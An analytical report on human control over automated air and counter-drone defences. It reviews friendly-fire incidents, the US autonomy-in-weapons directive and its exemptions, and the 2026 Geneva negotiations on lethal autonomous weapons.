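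Bode and Watts conclude that human control over specific engagements has become nearly meaningless. They argue that the systems are too complex and fast for operators to deliberate properly, and that successive upgrades have left operators with less and less to do. They think an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation outside, and be able to question the system's output. Crews in the cases they studied often lacked all three.

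States have used automated air defence systems for decades with little public debate about the operator's role. Bode and Watts also argue that this has affected norms, or shared ideas of what is appropriate, by making a very small role seem normal. They say this could weaken any standard of meaningful human control that diplomats agree on.

There is some evidence for such a norm. In 2020 even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to remain under meaningful human control, because they operate within tight limits, target munitions and allow a person to override them. Hawley reports that an American requirement for "positive human control" had never been clearly defined and had little effect on how engineers designed these systems. Decision-makers considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

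The F-18 case also supports Bode and Watts' view that limits set in advance cannot replace judgement at the time of the engagement. The batteries were supposed to fire automatically only at ballistic missiles, which was a narrow and sensible limit. But a false track fitted that category, and the missile fired at it hit the F-18.

But not all of these failures show that automation had displaced human judgement. On the Vincennes, the crew identified the aircraft, the correct altitude was available, and the captain gave the order to fire. The five wrongful shoot-downs also cannot show how often oversight works, because investigators examine shots that should not have happened, while an operator who stops a bad engagement leaves no wreckage and often no public record.

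Practice has not always moved towards less human control. The Air Force tightened its control over Patriot after 2003. Bode and Watts' more cautious statement, that control has become meaningless "in some situations", fits the evidence better than their broader claim. The norm is plausible but hard to test, since states may accept a small human role because they are used to it from air defence or because they face the same shortage of time.

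### Mistakes since 2024

In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired at a drone over the Red Sea and missed. Germany's defence ministry confirmed that the drone was not hostile, and German media identified it as an American Reaper. In December 2024, US Central Command announced that the cruiser USS Gettysburg had mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18, also over the Red Sea. Both crew members survived. The Gettysburg carried Aegis, as the Vincennes had.

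Three days later, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the airliner while Ukrainian drones were in the area. This is the clearest recent case of a defence against drones harming bystanders.

The opposite mistake is to let a hostile drone through because it looks friendly. This may have happened in January 2024 at Tower 22, a base in Jordan where a drone killed three American soldiers. Unnamed US officials told the Associated Press soon afterwards that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning at the same time. According to other early reports, the attacking drone may have flown too low for the base to detect, so it is not established that the defenders confused the two.

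These announcements confirm that forces still misidentify aircraft and drones, but they do not show how much automation contributed. Either a tired officer reading a radar plot or software with a faulty classifier could make any of these mistakes.

### Terminal guidance and target selection in Ukraine

Ukraine now has more experience of automated drone interception than almost any other country. Descriptions of it often confuse terminal guidance with autonomous target selection. In terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and the interceptor steers itself through the last part of the flight. In autonomous target selection, the software also chooses the target.

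*Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief about Ukrainian practice, says full autonomy is still rare. Most systems keep an operator who approves or supervises engagements, and use autonomy to guide the drone at the end of its flight, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions. Wouters similarly describes interceptors that keep following a target after an operator has locked on.

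The article presents the Octopus interceptor as an exception, designed to detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. It gives no technical source for this. Most importantly, it does not make clear whether Octopus searches an area and attacks any drone that fits its criteria, or whether someone first directs it to a particular radar track. In the second case, a person or another system would still have selected the target.

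Terminal guidance can also direct an interceptor to the wrong target. The Patriot missile that hit the F-18 was using its own seeker at the end of its flight, and the seeker picked up an aircraft that nobody had selected. The camera on van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor also locked onto the wrong object. An interceptor that loses its target near other aircraft could do the same, even if the operator chose the right target. Safety therefore depends partly on whether the interceptor can detect that it has lost the approved target, and whether it then aborts or searches for another.

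Ukraine also uses software to find targets on the ground, and the number it finds raises doubts about how carefully people can check them. According to The Cipher Brief, a platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 Russian assets a week, which people then validate. That is about one every 50 seconds, around the clock. A large team could manage this, but the article does not give the number of analysts. It recommends that armed forces treat approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign. Such rates are a sensible reason to investigate, but they do not prove that people are approving targets without checking them properly.

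### When holding fire costs lives

In May 1987, fourteen months before the Vincennes fired on the airliner, an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew was watching the jet, but the captain decided not to engage it. The Navy then gave commanders in the Gulf more freedom to fire first to prevent another such attack, but this also made the Vincennes' mistake more likely.

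Supporters of faster automation can reasonably point to cases like the Stark. Navies developed automatic close-in guns largely because anti-ship missiles left crews too little time to aim and fire by hand. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a large missile attack requires a high degree of automation. He warns that operators who trust the system too little and insist on controlling every step can be overwhelmed, and the same would apply in a swarm attack.

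The number of people automation has saved is harder to establish. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 did not hit friendly aircraft, and the system intercepted several Iraqi missiles. But official claims of success can be badly wrong. After the 1991 war, official statistics credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the overall figure below 9 per cent. The figures differed partly because the official count included cases where a Patriot missile had exploded close to a Scud without necessarily destroying it.

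Even an accurate count of interceptions would not show what the automation added, because a crew in semi-automatic mode might have stopped some of the same missiles. Armed forces could compare the two modes in exercises, but they keep most of the relevant data secret.

Experience with crewed aircraft also applies only partly to drones. An airliner follows a published route, carries a transponder and has a pilot who may answer the radio. Many friendly drones have none of these, so an air-defence crew that can misidentify an airliner may find drones even harder to identify. But Iran Air 655 was approaching at roughly three times the speed of a Shahed, so a crew would have more time to examine a single Shahed detected at the same distance, though it would lose this advantage against a swarm.

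Mistakes involving drones are also less likely to become public. The loss of an airliner leads to an international investigation, and the loss of a fighter usually leads to a military one. A unit that shoots down its own small drone may replace it without an investigation. Unless armed forces record these cases, along with the occasions when an operator correctly stopped an engagement, the most relevant evidence about oversight will be lost.

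## National military rules on supervised defensive weapons

Governments write the rules under which their armed forces let weapons fire by themselves, but few publish those rules in detail. The United States does, mainly in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, so it applies to jammers as well as missiles. Because it is internal policy, not law, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

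### Who selects the target

The directive requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the phrase refers to the use of force in general, not to each shot. A commander who checks the flight plans and switches an airbase's guns to automatic for ten minutes may therefore meet the standard without seeing any of the drones the guns hit.

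The definitions depend on who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds them, ranks them and times the shot. This is roughly per-target approval. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated is autonomous. If its design lets an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which corresponds to supervision with veto. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator". The change makes little difference, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

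An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A type or model of target does not count as a group, so a weapon that carries out an order to attack "any Shahed tonight" is autonomous. If the operator instead approves twelve drones flying in formation towards the base, the operator has selected them and the weapon is still semi-autonomous. The directive does not limit the size of a group or specify how closely the operator must examine it, so one tap that approves a formation of 50 drones could count as selecting all of them.

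Interceptors that find their target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only targets the operator selected. This is easier to achieve over open sea than in airspace full of friendly drones.

### The senior review and who can skip it

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the system will stay within the time and area its commander intended and that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets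 or surroundings requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

Many counter-drone systems don't need this review. The exemption for local defence applies if the system meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop it.
- It selects and engages materiel (equipment), not people.
- It is for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks.
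- It defends an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

Separate exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment. The table applies the text to some invented cases.

| Counter-drone system | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Airbase gun that fires only at drones an operator has selected | No |
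| Airbase gun that selects drones in a mass attack, with an operator able to stop it | No |
| The same, with interceptors launched from a site some distance from the base | No |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed ship against drones | No |
| Jammer that selects drones without supervision | No, if it qualifies as non-lethal |
| Gun that selects drones, with no way for an operator to stop it | Yes |
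| Supervised interceptors that hunt drones along a front line, with no particular base or vehicle to defend | Yes |
| Supervised gun at an unstaffed depot | Apparently yes |

The glossary defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation". Fifty drones arriving together would surely qualify. A lone quadcopter that the crew can watch for five minutes seems to be neither, so leaving the guns in automatic mode for it might fall outside the exemption. Regional commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exemptions, but under the directive they decide for themselves when an attack has become a saturation attack.

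The exemption has also widened. The Department of Defense's 2012 policy allowed supervised weapons for the static defence of staffed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 version adds networked defence, in which the weapon is away from what it defends, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities, told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon system. He was right about the general standard, but the additions matter for drone defence because interceptors and sensors often work best some distance from what they protect.

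### The duties that remain

An exempt system skips only the senior review. The armed service that buys it must record why it qualifies, both before formal development and before fielding, and must still meet these requirements:

- **Testing.** The service tests hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. It looks for unexpected behaviour and tests again after changes.
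- **Legal review.** Lawyers check the weapon against domestic and international law, in particular the law of war.
- **Control.** Trained operators need clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions, and a display that shows its status and what it will do by itself.
- **Training.** The service certifies that operators know what the system can do and can exercise appropriate judgement.

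The requirement to show the system's status addresses the kind of confusion that led to the F-18 shoot-down in 2003, but it has no practical effect until crews have such a display and practise with it.

The directive sets no numerical standards for these duties, such as how many seconds an operator needs, how many wrongful engagements are tolerable or how many friendly aircraft a test should include. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. This is sensible, since a gun that never fired would avoid unintended engagements but provide no defence. But the directive does not establish whether a 14 per cent chance of catching the friendly drone, as in the earlier veto example, is acceptable.

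The directive assigns a research official to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so other documents may contain stricter figures. Independent scrutiny also varies, because the Pentagon's operational test director approves test plans only for major programmes and others placed under that office's oversight. A cheap interceptor drone may fall into neither group, in which case the service that wants it also judges its tests.

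### Lost links and unreliable sensors

Under the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communication, it could not select any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence. In principle the definitions impose the same limit, because a weapon that began choosing its own targets would no longer be semi-autonomous. But an engineer designing an interceptor would have found the old rule easier to apply.

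Under the definitions in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, operators of supervised weapons must be able to end an engagement even after a weapon system failure, including one caused by degraded communications or jamming. Together, these definitions suggest that an interceptor does not qualify as supervised if the only way to stop it is a radio link that an enemy can jam. It would also need some automatic way to stop. The Pentagon may interpret the definitions more loosely, and the directive does not require any particular response to a lost link.

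As a general fallback, the directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or request more operator input if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. This helps if the weapon can detect the problem, but a misaligned radar, like the one on the Iranian vehicle in 2020, can make an airliner appear to be inside the permitted area without any sign of a fault. The directive also lists decoys and spoofing as causes of failure, but it does not specify how certain an identification must be before the weapon fires.

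### What the 2021 statement got wrong

Colonel Pelini, the Pentagon counter-drone official, said in 2021 that policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". The policy's text supports this criticism, because the 2012 version, then in force, explicitly allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets in local defence. Pelini's "at some point" might cover a commander who switches the weapon on, but he also said his office had no authority to take the human out of the loop.

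He may still have correctly described what his forces could do. The directive allows certain weapons but does not oblige anyone to use them. A service may have bought a system that has only a semi-autonomous mode, or approved a system only for that mode. Rules of engagement may require approval for each shot even when the machine can fire without it, as the Air Force required of Patriot batteries after 2003. Separate legislation governs the use of counter-drone systems at certain sites in the United States.

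In practice, human oversight can also be looser than the directive was meant to ensure. A weapon still meets the definition of semi-autonomous if its operators approve every recommendation without checking, although the software has in effect selected the targets.

Official statements since then have not cleared up the confusion. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx has been able to select and strike targets autonomously for decades, so the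 claim is true only if older automated weapons don't count as AI or if their automatic modes don't involve critical decisions.

A commentary in War on the Rocks recommends dropping the "loop" language because it implies continuous human oversight, which even many conventional weapons lack. It prefers to refer to human judgement before someone deploys the weapon. That wording fits the directive better, but it would be misleading if it implied that someone also watches each engagement.

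### A revision order and faster approvals

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the 2023 directive and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for clearer definitions. It is unclear whether the department has published a new version since, so readers in December 2026 may need to check whether the 2023 text is still in force. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

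O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. If enacted, the provision would, unlike the directive, bind the department until Congress changed it.

The Pentagon has made counter-drone systems easier to approve. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim or conditional approval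 while the remaining paperwork continues.

The memo does not change the rules for using these systems, according to the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November.

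Much of this is reasonable, because repeating an identical safety test provides no new information and a base without a working defence is also at risk. But an official who refuses a request must now sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, which gives officials a reason to approve doubtful requests. Much also depends on what counts as a material change. A gun that passed its review at a desert base may have the same software at a base beside a civil airport, but the aircraft around it are different.

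### Britain, NATO, the European Union and China

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that someone sets beforehand. The policy has no separate category for defensive weapons, but the ministry argues that real-time supervision could sometimes be too slow, citing the defence of ships against hypersonic missiles. A 2024 ministry directive, JSP 936, requires teams to test AI and manage its risks throughout its life. A treaty also obliges Britain to review the legality of new weapons.

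NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles for responsible use. Under two of them, which closely resemble the Pentagon's AI principles, systems need well-defined uses and testing within those uses, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy does not distinguish defence from attack. NATO's members own nearly all the weapons and each decides how to authorise its own, so allied batteries in neighbouring sectors may follow different rules.

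The European Union regulates autonomous weapons mainly through funding. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions in strikes against humans. It still allows funding for early-warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. A gun designed to shoot down drones is therefore probably eligible on both grounds, since it does not target humans and it is defensive. The regulation does not restrict what member states buy with their own money. The EU's AI Act does not restrict these purchases either, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes.

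China published its position in a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks. The paper lists five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including having no human control throughout the task, being impossible to stop once started, and killing indiscriminately. It seems to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five, which would make almost any counter-drone system acceptable. However, the paper is a diplomatic position and does not show what orders Chinese air-defence crews receive.

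| | Who may authorise | Defence treated differently? | Required testing | Degraded sensing or links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Three senior officials, or ordinary procurement channels if exempt | Yes, exempt from senior review | Realistic tests, repeated after changes | Listed as causes of failure; general duty to stop or ask the operator |
| United Kingdom | Depends on the context | No separate category | Testing throughout the system's life | General duty of robustness |
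| NATO | Member states | No | Testing within defined uses | General ability to deactivate |
| European Union | Member states; the EU decides only on its funding | Yes, for funding | None in the funding exclusion | Not addressed there |
| China | Not specified | No | No detailed standard | Weapon must be possible to stop |

The American text is by far the most detailed of the published positions, so its gaps are easier to find. None of the positions specifies what a supervised weapon must do when it loses its link to the operator.

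### Should defence have easier rules?

The usual argument for treating defensive systems differently is that they have little time to react, protect a limited area and fire at machines. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, partly accepts this. As a US Army platoon leader in Afghanistan, he approved fire on the wrong location, wounding two of his own soldiers. He opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in ground combat, but thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there are fewer sources of confusion.

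Drone defence often happens outside structured airspace, where small drones fly low among birds, buildings and other people's drones. Structured airspace does not always prevent mistakes either, since Iran Air 655 was shot down in a civil corridor. Ramos made his own mistake when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same wrong conclusion. Requiring a person to decide would not have helped there, but he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have.

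The shortage of time during an attack is a good reason to let a weapon fire without approval for each target, but a much weaker reason to skip the senior review, which takes place months or years earlier. Long experience with supervised defences is a better reason for the exemption, though that experience includes the shooting down of two friendly jets in 2003. If a system is urgently needed, the deputy secretary can already waive the review.

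The area may not be very limited if the defender moves. As an invented example, suppose a gun can hit drones within three kilometres. At a fixed base, it covers about 28 square kilometres. On a convoy that drives 100 kilometres in a straight line, it covers about 628 square kilometres over the day, and someone has to know about friendly and civil flights over all of it. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader because it does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. The drone-warfare analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this addition made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. An army could send such a vehicle deep into enemy territory and describe whatever it shoots there as self-defence.

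Firing only at machines protects people if the system identifies its targets correctly. The American exemption covers "materiel" targets, and military usage normally counts aircraft as materiel, so the wording does not clearly exclude a crewed jet. Near a city, even a correct shot can drop wreckage on a street. The senior reviewers have to check that a design accounts for risks to non-targets, but exempt systems skip this review. The legal review and tests of exempt systems should cover the same risks, though the directive doesn't require test scenarios to include a city.

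Rules also tend to widen in wartime, as the US Navy's did after the attack on the Stark. A commander under nightly attack could keep guns in automatic mode for weeks, at first only for mass attacks and then for every contact. Each step might seem justified, and there would be no new senior review unless someone reported that the exemption no longer covered the weapon.

A narrower exemption could keep the benefit of speed. It could cover fixed sites with no regular civil traffic, end after a set period unless renewed, and require a test in which some of the approaching aircraft are friendly. Systems near cities or on moving vehicles would go through the senior review. This would delay some useful weapons, but the waiver would still be available in an emergency.

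## International negotiations on autonomous weapons and defensive systems

Governments discuss common rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons. The text is not a treaty, and in November the parties gave the experts two more years. Until a treaty exists, counter-drone crews in wartime must follow the existing law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law.

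### The law that already applies

Most of the relevant rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, though the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under the protocol, violence against an enemy is an attack even when it is defensive, so a crew that shoots down an incoming drone has to follow the same basic rules as a crew that bombs a bridge.

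The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. An incoming Shahed drone is a military objective, but a television crew's quadcopter is a civilian object, even though nobody is on board. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but the law sets no ratio for judging this. In drone defence, much of the expected harm comes from wreckage, stray rounds and warheads that explode on the ground. A shot that is clearly lawful over the sea may be unlawful over a block of flats. But if the drone is about to hit a fuel depot beside the flats, letting it fly on could cause more harm.

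Attackers must also take feasible precautions, including verifying the target and choosing weapons and tactics that reduce the danger to civilians. If the battery has one interceptor left and faces two equally dangerous drones, it should normally engage the one over an empty field. An allocation formula that counts only damage to the airbase would treat the two as equal.

States have to review new weapons before using them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute traces this duty to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. For an automated battery, a useful review has to cover the software and the place where it will be used, as well as the gun.

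An uncrewed target reduces the danger to people but does not remove it. People may be underneath the drone, or on board if the "drone" is really an airliner. Mistaking an airliner for a drone is not automatically a violation. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, cites an appeal judgment in the Karadžić war-crimes case, in which the judges considered what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific target, given the information available. If a crew trusted a wrong label, much would then depend on whether it was reasonable to trust the software, which is hard to judge if nobody has measured how often the software is wrong.

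These rules apply only in armed conflict. A police unit that shoots down a drone at an airport in peacetime has to follow domestic law and human rights law instead.

### Who verifies a drone that has not taken off yet

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether a given kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is of that kind. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still confirm that the vehicle on the screen is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

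Suppose a commander switches an airbase battery to automatic at 8 p.m. and it fires at a drone at 2 a.m. At 8 p.m. the commander can decide that Shaheds are lawful targets, approve the signature library and set how closely a track must match it. But the drone may not have taken off yet, so nobody can confirm what it is. The proportionality judgement also depends on what will be underneath the drone when the gun fires, which nobody can know at 8 p.m. Sari concludes that the duties to verify targets and judge proportionality continue after activation, and that a system which selects its own targets must do part of the verification itself.

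According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, disagrees and holds that people must make the legal judgements and cannot delegate them to a machine. The commander would have to be satisfied at 8 p.m. that every strike the battery might make would be lawful. This is realistic only if the commander can restrict what the battery may engage, where, for how long and in what situations, so the ICRC proposes strict limits on all of these.

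Sari objects that matching sensor data against a library is already part of the verification that the law requires, so technical and legal tasks overlap. He also points out that the ICRC wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, which the machine does in an automatic system. He argues that if people had to complete every legal judgement before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not claim that.

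His argument is strongest for weapons like Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on radars whose signals match its library. A counter-drone battery usually has an operator at a screen who can check some targets. But in the earlier example, one operator could examine only seven of 50 drones in 70 seconds, so the machine would have to assess the other 43 on its own.

Sari sees three options for duties that arise after activation. The system can hand the decision back to a person, which may take too long during a swarm attack. It can make the judgement itself, though current systems are widely thought incapable of weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can hold fire whenever civilians or civilian objects might be harmed. The last option is technically the easiest, but an attacker who knew about it could route drones over housing.

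### From the December 2025 draft to the September 2026 text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters, or if someone uses it only to destroy objects.

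The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had presented a revised draft the day before. Hours before adoption, he stated for the record how the group understood the characterisation. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of automatic transcripts that are not official records. The table compares the December draft with the text as he described it in September, though details could still have changed before adoption.

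| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Components that "can" identify, select and engage | System "is capable of" doing so, whatever its purpose or primary function |
| A person sets only the type of target | System still counts | System still counts |
| A person determines the specific target or group | No express exclusion | System does not count |
| Use that only damages objects | System still counts | System still counts |
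| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Making or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph deleted |

The deleted paragraph would have restricted manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer. According to the Chair, some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, but "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

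For air defence, the most important addition excludes systems when a person has determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the Chair's example of such a group is a particular formation that personnel have identified. A system is not excluded if personnel name only a class of target and the system works out which objects belong to it.

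Delegations had argued over this exclusion all week. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had determined each member. Ireland worried about a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer the system operates and the further it travels, according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to depend also on the moment and circumstances of the engagement.

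Israel replied on 1 September that what matters is who chooses the target, not exactly when the weapon hits it. China pointed out that some weapons since the First World War have been activated passively, so their operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. It argued that requiring this knowledge would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the characterisation of autonomous weapons. In the same United Nations transcript, Singapore argued that operators can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine them, because the weather and the enemy may change.

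Ireland's worry applies to drone defence too. An operator might select a formation 15 kilometres away, and two minutes later it might have split up or crossed the path of a friendly drone. The Chair's recorded understanding does not give a time after which the operator's selection expires.

### Would a counter-drone battery fall under the text?

A hypothetical battery at an airbase has a radar, two guns, a dozen explosive interceptor drones and a jammer. Whether it falls under the characterisation depends on what it can do and how its crew selects targets.

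| Battery and its use | Lethal autonomous weapon system? |
|---|---|
| Guns have no automatic mode and an operator selects each drone | No |
| Operator selects one formation flying towards the base | No, on the Chair's reading |
| Guns select drones, and an operator can veto | Yes |
| Commander authorises fire at any Shahed over the sea tonight | Yes |
| Guns have an automatic mode, but an operator selects each drone tonight | Unclear |
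| Operator approves 50 scattered drones with one tap | Unclear |
| Jammer selects drones by itself | Unclear |

A battery whose operator can veto an engagement still falls under the characterisation, because its guns can select and engage targets if the operator does nothing. It is harder to classify a battery with an automatic mode that its crew is not using. The Chair stressed that what matters is a system's capability, which suggests that the battery always counts. But the exclusion depends on who determined the target of an attack, which suggests that the same battery stops counting whenever an operator selects the drones. On the second reading, switching modes would change the battery's status, and diplomats would need to decide which duties apply before the crew switches to automatic mode.

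It is unclear whether the exclusion covers the 50 scattered drones because delegations understood "group" differently. Norway's example of a specific group was a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. Norway thought the exclusion would not cover several targets in different parts of the battlefield, even if an operator had determined each one. The Chair required only that the personnel had determined the grouping themselves. Under either reading, it remains unclear how carefully the operator has to look at each drone.

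Whether the characterisation covers the jammer may depend on how it describes force. Israel and Greece supported adding "with lethal force", while Belgium and Denmark worried that this would leave out some weapons. Denmark preferred just "force". Belgium wanted to drop the addition but could accept "with force" as a compromise. The Chair's later reference to "the manner of engagement" suggests that the text kept some such phrase. A gun would meet either wording, because it can kill people even if the crew fires only at machines, but a jammer might meet neither.

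Grigoraș and Mușat proposed a design in which a person confirms which tracks are hostile and the system then engages them. This design probably falls outside the characterisation. Sari argues that if people have positively identified each specific target, the system is in practice engaging targets that people have already chosen. He would drop "identify" from the list of functions, so that a whole system could not be exempted because a person contributed slightly to that step. The group had dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it in December.

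Neither a defensive purpose nor an uncrewed target exempts the battery from the characterisation. The Chair said the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function, and uses that only damage objects remain included. Panama argued on 31 August that limiting the text to weapons that kill would be a mistake because the law protects civilian objects as well as civilians. In its statement before adoption, Türkiye said the restrictions should not prevent self-protection functions, but it did not claim that such functions fall outside the characterisation.

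States could still exempt air defence later. The December draft leaves room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Türkiye noted that the September text remained open to future understandings. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a disarmament group that favours a treaty, reports the argument that the characterisation can be broad because it does not by itself ban anything. The rules that follow from the characterisation matter more to an airbase commander than the characterisation itself.

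### Control, limits and a way to stop

The December draft forbids the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Supervised counter-drone guns need not break either rule. The GGE on LAWS also lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
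- limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism with which the system destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself
- a defined perimeter and use only against military objects.

A commander could meet these limits by authorising the battery in advance for 30 minutes, over one stretch of sea, against small aircraft without transponders, with at most 40 engagements. If 50 drones arrived, the battery would stop after 40 engagements until someone renewed the authorisation. The pause could give someone time to notice that a fault had labelled a flock of birds hostile, but during a real attack it might let drones through. The draft includes no suggested figures, so the commander could also set the limit at 4,000 engagements.

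The requirement for a human to assess the legal obligations can be read in two ways. Sari thinks a person must be answerable for the assessment but may delegate parts of it to the machine. The other reading, which is closer to the ICRC's, requires a person to make the whole assessment. The difference would matter a great deal for the 43 drones that the operator in the earlier example had no time to examine.

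The deactivation clause helps when an operator loses the link to an interceptor, a case that the national rules described earlier mostly leave open. The interceptor would still satisfy the December wording if it disarmed itself. But the wording does not set a time limit for "timely" deactivation. Several short-range systems can engage about six seconds after detection, so a shutdown that takes ten seconds would come too late to stop the first shot.

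The drafts' description of the human role changed several times. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 draft that would have banned autonomous weapons operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025 the draft no longer contained this as a separate ban. It treated human judgement and control as necessary for legal compliance and listed measures to ensure them.

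In March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care", according to a campaigner's account of the session (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations considered this too weak. The later phrase, "control and human judgment", keeps both ideas but no longer puts "human" directly before "control". According to the United Nations transcript of its statement, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text clarified that humans exercise the control.

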